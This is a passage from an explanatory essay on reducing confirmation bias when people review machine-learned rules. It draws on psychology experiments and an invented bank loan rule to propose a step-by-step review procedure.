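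A tree and a fitted set of weights do not always agree, so the researchers should use only models that they can express exactly in both formats, such as the loan rule and its points score. They should also give participants enough time. González and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure strengthens belief bias, and people paid a fixed fee for online tasks have a reason to hurry. A format that seems to amplify bias among hurried participants may not do so in a careful review.

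The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point amplification in the bank example at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 710 decisions in each of the table's four cells. If each person judged one wrong model, that would take more than 2,800 people. In Cau and Spano's experiment, the group that saw rules made about 144 decisions on wrong predictions. Fewer people would be enough if each judged several models, because the researchers could compare how the same person treated welcome and unwelcome ones. But to supply as many decisions, fifty credit officers would each have to judge 57 wrong models, plus the correct models mixed in among them.

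## Review procedures and displays that reduce the bias

A bank that already uses learned rules has to review them, even though nobody has yet properly compared review formats. The bank can change the instructions it gives reviewers, how they test a rule, or what the software displays. Researchers have tested several such changes, nearly all of them on tasks other than reviewing learned rules.

### Instructions to cover both sides

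Kliegr and colleagues recommend explicitly telling analysts to consider evidence for and against a hypothesis. They rely on an experiment in Wolfe and Britt's *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation* (2008), in which such instructions cut "myside bias" from 50% to 27.5%. Wolfe and Britt asked 86 psychology students to write an essay for or against requiring every student at their university to take two years of mathematics. The researchers designed the proposal to be unpopular, and all but two students disagreed with it. Before writing, students could read up to 16 short web pages, eight on each side, and take notes.

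Forty-six students could choose how many pages to read. The other 40 also had to read enough for "a balanced understanding of the issue", including pages from both sides. An essay counted as biased only if it left out the opposing side completely.

| Side the student argued | Ordinary instructions | Balanced instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Against the proposal (the popular view) | 14 of 25 biased (56%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
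| For the proposal | 9 of 21 (43%) | 9 of 21 (43%) |
| Both | 23 of 46 (50%) | 11 of 40 (27.5%) |

All of the improvement came from students who defended the popular view, and nearly all of them held that view themselves. A credit officer who recommends a rule she likes is in the same position. The groups were small, though, and a standard 95% interval for the overall drop runs from about 2 to 43 percentage points.

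The instructions had little effect on what students read. All but one student opened at least one page from the opposing side, and the average student opened about seven of the eight. The instructions did affect their notes and essays. Among students who knew their side in advance and had ordinary instructions, 42% noted nothing from the other side, compared with 4% of everyone else. At the bank, such an instruction would therefore be more likely to change what the officer writes in her report than which files she pulls.

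The experiment also probably did not measure confirmation bias. Students who argued for a proposal they disliked left out the other side about as often as those who argued against it, and hardly any students came to support the proposal during the experiment. Wolfe and Britt conclude that the cause was a mistaken idea of what a good argument needs, not personal belief. The instruction is still worth giving, because a committee that reads the officer's report needs to see the objections to the rule. It takes only one sentence, and the balanced essays scored slightly higher for quality.

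A longer lesson may be less effective. In their second experiment, Wolfe and Britt gave some students a paragraph that told them to address the opposing side, and it had no detectable effect. Another paragraph argued that a good argument needs more than facts. Among students who did well on reasoning questions from a law school admission test, it raised the share of essays that mentioned the other side from 46% to 71%, but among those who did badly, the share fell from 90% to 57%. A bank should test the wording of its instructions before putting them in a manual.

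### Considering the opposite

Other instructions try to change how people weigh evidence. Lord, Preston and Lepper (1984), in *Considering the opposite a corrective strategy for social judgement*, argued that people are biased because they fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. Their two experiments, with 150 participants, covered how people judge new evidence on social issues and how they test an impression of someone's personality. Participants were either told to consider the opposite or given materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. In both experiments, these methods reduced bias more than asking people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

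The credit officer could ask herself whether she would have made the same objection if the records had produced the opposite rule. Suppose the branch did not record some repayment dates, and she rejects a rule that favours temporary workers for that reason. If she would have accepted a rule against temporary workers despite the missing dates, they are a poor reason to reject this one.

The question works better for specific faults than for her overall trust in the records. As the example of the miscoded branches showed, she can reasonably be more wary of the records behind a surprising rule until she has checked them. But once she has found a fault, its seriousness does not depend on which rule she hoped for. The exercise takes a few minutes per objection and relies on her answering honestly.

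### Delay and teaching

Kliegr and colleagues cite two studies in which slowing down or delaying the final judgment reduced confirmation bias. They suggest that software should let analysts mark interesting rules and return to them later, as the rule-learning program EasyMiner does. A delay gives an analyst time to look for evidence she has missed, but she could also use it to think of more objections to a rule she dislikes.

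There is less evidence that teaching people about the bias reduces it. Kliegr and colleagues cite a study by Barberia and colleagues in which teaching adolescents about cognitive illusions helped with positive testing. Positive testing is often sensible and is not confirmation bias, so the result is weak evidence that such teaching would help a credit officer with strong opinions. Kliegr and colleagues also warn that psychologists have done little research on reducing biases in general, with mixed results, and that the review's own suggestions still need testing.

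### Two named rules in the 2-4-6 task

People test hypotheses better when they have a second one to test. In the original 2-4-6 task, only about 20% of participants find the rule on their first attempt. In 1980, Tweney and colleagues instead asked participants to discover two rules, called Dax and Med. Dax covers every set of three increasing numbers, and Med covers all other sets. The experimenter tells participants that 2-4-6 is a Dax, then labels each set they propose as Dax or Med. This task is logically the same as the original, because "Med" means what "no" meant there. Yet *Dual-goal facilitation in Wason's 2–4–6 task* (Gale and Ball, 2006) reports that the success rate rises to over 60%.

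Tweney and colleagues suspected that people treat a "no" as a failure and do not learn from it, but do learn from "Med" because it is information about a rule they are trying to find. Wharton and colleagues proposed that the second goal makes positive testing useful. A participant who thinks Dax means "equal steps" will guess that Med means "unequal steps" and try 1-2-9 as an example of Med. The answer is "Dax", which shows that both guesses are wrong. Other researchers have suggested that people with two goals simply try more sets, or more varied ones.

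Gale and Ball (2005), in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task*, favour another explanation, that people need a contrast that draws attention to the right property. They gave 43 students the task with two rules, Dax and Med, and told them that 2-4-6 was a Dax. Each student proposed exactly ten sets and had one guess. Of the students given 6-4-2 as the example of a Med, 17 of 23 (74%) found the Dax rule, compared with only 4 of the 20 (20%) given 4-4-4. Successful students did not propose more varied sets than the others, or noticeably more sets with unequal steps, but all of them tried at least one descending set.

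The first example comes close to giving away the answer, since 6-4-2 is 2-4-6 in reverse. But the contrast has to isolate the right property. In Gale and Ball (2012), *Contrast class cues and performance facilitation in a hypothesis-testing task*, 6-4-2 again worked better than 4-4-4, and also better than 9-8-1, which descends but in unequal steps.

People can learn to look for such contrasts themselves. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, Branchini, Burro and Bianchi (2023) gave some of their 120 participants a short training session before the ordinary one-rule task. The session used shapes, to avoid hinting at the answer, and taught participants to list the properties of an example and then try the opposite of each. Trained participants found the rule more often and sooner than untrained ones. *Utilities in the 2-4-6 Task* likewise concludes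 that people are willing to propose sets that break the rule when that helps them reach their goal.

These changes improve how people search when they have only a guess to test. No one in the experiments had a firm opinion about the answer, so it is uncertain how much a named rival would help the credit officer.

### A rival for the loan rule

The obvious alternative to the loan rule is the same rule without its contract condition. This payment-only rule predicts default for every borrower who missed a payment. As before, the files to pull are those of the 150 borrowers who missed a payment and had permanent contracts.

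Before she opens them, the officer should write down what default rate she expects. The payment-only rule implies 80%, the same as for temporary workers. Suppose she expects 60%, because she thinks permanent workers are safer. If she then draws ten files and finds eight defaults, the likelihood ratio in favour of the rival is

(0.8/0.6)⁸ × (0.2/0.4)² ≈ 2.5.

If her odds were 9 to 1 that contracts matter, they should fall to about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%. If she instead counts all 150 and finds 120 defaults, the same calculation favours 80% over 60% by about 900,000 to 1. If she had written nothing down, she could have seen the 80% rate and decided it was roughly what she had expected.

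Gale and Ball chose 6-4-2 because they knew the answer. A reviewer does not know in advance which condition is unnecessary, so she needs one rival for each condition, and a program can do the counting.

### Exceptions, missed cases and dropped conditions

Suppose 200 of the 750 borrowers without a missed payment had temporary contracts. The software could then display the following table beside the loan rule.

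| Condition dropped | Loans the rule then covers | Share that defaulted | Default rate among the added loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80% | |
| Temporary contract | 250 | 80% | 120 of 150 (80%) |
| Missed payment | 300 | 27% | 0 of 200 (0%) |

The second row shows that borrowers excluded by the contract condition default just as often as the ones it keeps. The third shows that the missed payment condition is essential. The last column is the most useful, because a large group of covered loans can hide what happens in a small added group. If dropping a condition added only five loans to the original 100, the overall rate would hardly change even if all five borrowers had repaid.

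Dropping one condition at a time can mislead when two conditions overlap. If a rule required both a missed payment and a late fee, and every missed payment led to a late fee, the display would show that either condition could be removed. The reviewer might then delete both. She should remove one and have the program count again before deciding on the other.

For the loan rule, the software can also list individual loans drawn at random from the 20 exceptions and the 120 missed cases. If such a list appears beside every rule, the officer sees exceptions whether or not she likes the rule. She may still explain them away, as Edwards and Smith's students did with arguments they disliked. The list can also make a good rule look bad, because stories of borrowers who repaid are more vivid than a count of the 80 defaults the rule covers. The list should therefore give the totals and include a few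 of those defaults for comparison.

These displays change which evidence the reviewer sees, and their main drawback is the time they take to read. The argument for them relies on arithmetic and on experiments with other tasks, because none of the studies of learned rules described so far tested them.

### Algorithms that search for contradictions

A program can also look for rules that conflict with what the reviewer believes. Silberschatz and Tuzhilin proposed in the mid-1990s that a pattern is interesting if it is unexpected given the user's beliefs. They distinguished hard beliefs, which the user will not give up, from soft beliefs, which the user holds to some degree and can revise. A pattern that contradicts a hard belief suggests an error in the data. The more a pattern would change the strength of a soft belief, the more interesting it is.

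Padmanabhan and Tuzhilin turned the idea into a search algorithm in 1998. The user states a belief as a rule, "if *X*, then *Y*". A learned rule "if *A*, then *B*" is unexpected if *B* contradicts *Y*, if enough cases satisfy both *A* and *X*, and if the rule "if *A* and *X*, then *B*" also holds in the data. At the invented bank, with a minimum confidence of 80% and a minimum support of 50 loans, the search could go as follows.

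1. The credit officer states her belief: if a temporary contract, then default.
2. The program takes the opposite outcome, repayment, and looks at the 300 loans with temporary contracts. Borrowers repaid 220 of them (73%), which is below the minimum confidence.
3. It adds further conditions and keeps the combinations that reach both minimums. One of them is "if a temporary contract and no missed payment, then repayment", which is right for all 200 loans it covers. This is an unexpected rule.
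4. It removes the officer's own condition from the unexpected rule to see whether a more general rule holds. "If no missed payment, then repayment" is right for all 750 loans it covers, so the program reports this rule too.

Searching for rules that contradict the officer's beliefs is nearly the reverse of using direction constraints, which Pazzani and colleagues used in the dementia study to remove conditions that contradicted the user's beliefs. Some of the rules the search finds will be flukes, because the program tries many combinations and the officer's beliefs are often right. The bank should check these rules on loans the program did not search.

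The method is also limited when the belief is a comparison. The officer may reply that she never thought every temporary worker would default, only that they are worse risks than comparable permanent workers. The unexpected rule does not contradict that belief. To test it, she has to compare temporary and permanent workers who missed a payment, which she can do with the table of dropped conditions. The program also cannot find rules that contradict a belief nobody has stated.

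Kliegr and colleagues suggest making unexpected rules and exceptions easy to reach from the rule under review. They base this on general advice that people should hear both sides of an argument to avoid overconfidence. They cite software that has included such links, but give no evidence that the links change reviewers' decisions.

### Evidence for and against each hypothesis

Software could leave out the recommendation instead of adding objections to it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes "evaluative AI," in which the person puts forward the options and the software gives evidence for and against each. He argues that recommendations tend to make people fixate on one answer, and that explanations that only justify that answer do little to help. He recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make fairly rarely and have time to explore.

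Miller's paper argues for the proposal but does not test it. Le, Miller and colleagues tested a version of it in *Towards the New XAI* (2024). Participants who saw evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied less on the machine than those who saw a recommendation, but they ignored good advice slightly more often.

For the loan rule, the software could present the hypothesis that contract type helps to predict default alongside the hypothesis that it does not. The evidence for the first is that 80% of covered borrowers defaulted, compared with 13% of all others. The evidence for the second is that borrowers who missed a payment defaulted at a rate of 80% under either type of contract. The second comparison is much stronger evidence because, as far as these records show, the borrowers differ only in their contracts. Listing the evidence in two columns of equal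 length could hide that difference in strength. The display also wouldn't stop the officer from being harder on the column she dislikes, as the students in the 1979 death penalty experiment were on the study that contradicted their views.

### Counter-explanations and overreliance

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested whether people benefit from reading why an AI might be wrong. Laypeople answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses from lists of symptoms, with advice from a simulated AI. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and its certainty, gave a final answer, learned the correct one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

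Some participants saw a counter-explanation whenever their last trust rating was above 8. It gave one or two reasons the machine's answer might be wrong, without rejecting the answer completely. At these moments, overreliance was 10% to 23% lower than among people who never saw counter-explanations, and final decisions were 8% to 20% more accurate. Showing counter-explanations on every problem helped less. In the version where the machine's stated confidence was too high, showing them every time led to worse results at high trust than showing none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people read counter-explanations less closely when they see them all the time.

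In the science task, a compulsory ten-second wait at moments of high trust also reduced overreliance and made final decisions more accurate, though it added no information. Part of the benefit of an extra explanation may therefore come from the time people spend on it.

In this experiment, overreliance was almost the reverse of confirmation bias. Srinivasan and Thomason counted only problems on which the participant's first answer differed from the machine's, and overreliance meant giving up one's own answer for a wrong one. Someone who always kept her first answer would have shown no overreliance, although she might have been badly biased. The counter-explanations did more than make people stubborn, because the combined rate of following bad advice and rejecting good advice also fell. Still, the experiment did not test what happens when the machine's answer matches a wrong belief, which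 is the main danger when the credit officer likes a rule.

A bank could adapt the method by showing extra objections when a rule agrees with beliefs the officer has recorded in advance. Nobody has shown that this would work. The result for constant counter-explanations also suggests that reviewers may stop reading lists of exceptions if one appears beside every rule. Keeping the lists short might help.

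### A review procedure for the loan rule

The steps below combine these remedies. Only the third step has direct support from experiments on learned rules, and those experiments measured which rules people preferred, not whether their prior beliefs influenced them less.

| Step | What the officer does | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record beliefs | Before she sees the rule, writes down how risky she thinks temporary workers are and how sure she is | Inferred |
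| 2. Check the records | Looks for faults in the loan data, still without seeing the rule | Inferred from the problem of counting a belief twice |
| 3. Read the figures | Compares 80 defaults in 100 covered loans (80%) with 120 in 900 others (13%) | Partly tested on learned rules: people used confidence when they saw it. Tests of adding percentages to counts used a politically charged table |
| 4. Test rivals | Predicts the default rate among the loans that each condition excludes, then sees the count | Inferred from the 2-4-6 task with two rules |
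| 5. Read files | Reads a few exceptions, missed cases and covered defaults, drawn at random | Inferred from the selection task |
| 6. Write the report | Gives evidence on both sides and asks whether she would raise the same objections to the opposite rule | Inferred: tested on essays and social judgments |
| 7. Decide later | Returns to the report the next day before she accepts or rejects the rule | Inferred: tested on other tasks |

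The program does the counting, so steps 2, 5 and 6 take most of the officer's time. A bank with hundreds of rules could use the full procedure for the rules that affect the most borrowers and only steps 1, 3 and 4 for the rest.

The decision on the loan rule depends on step 4, where the officer predicts 60% for permanent workers who missed a payment and the program shows 80%. She should reject the rule as written and propose the payment-only rule, which the bank can then test on loans the learner did not use.
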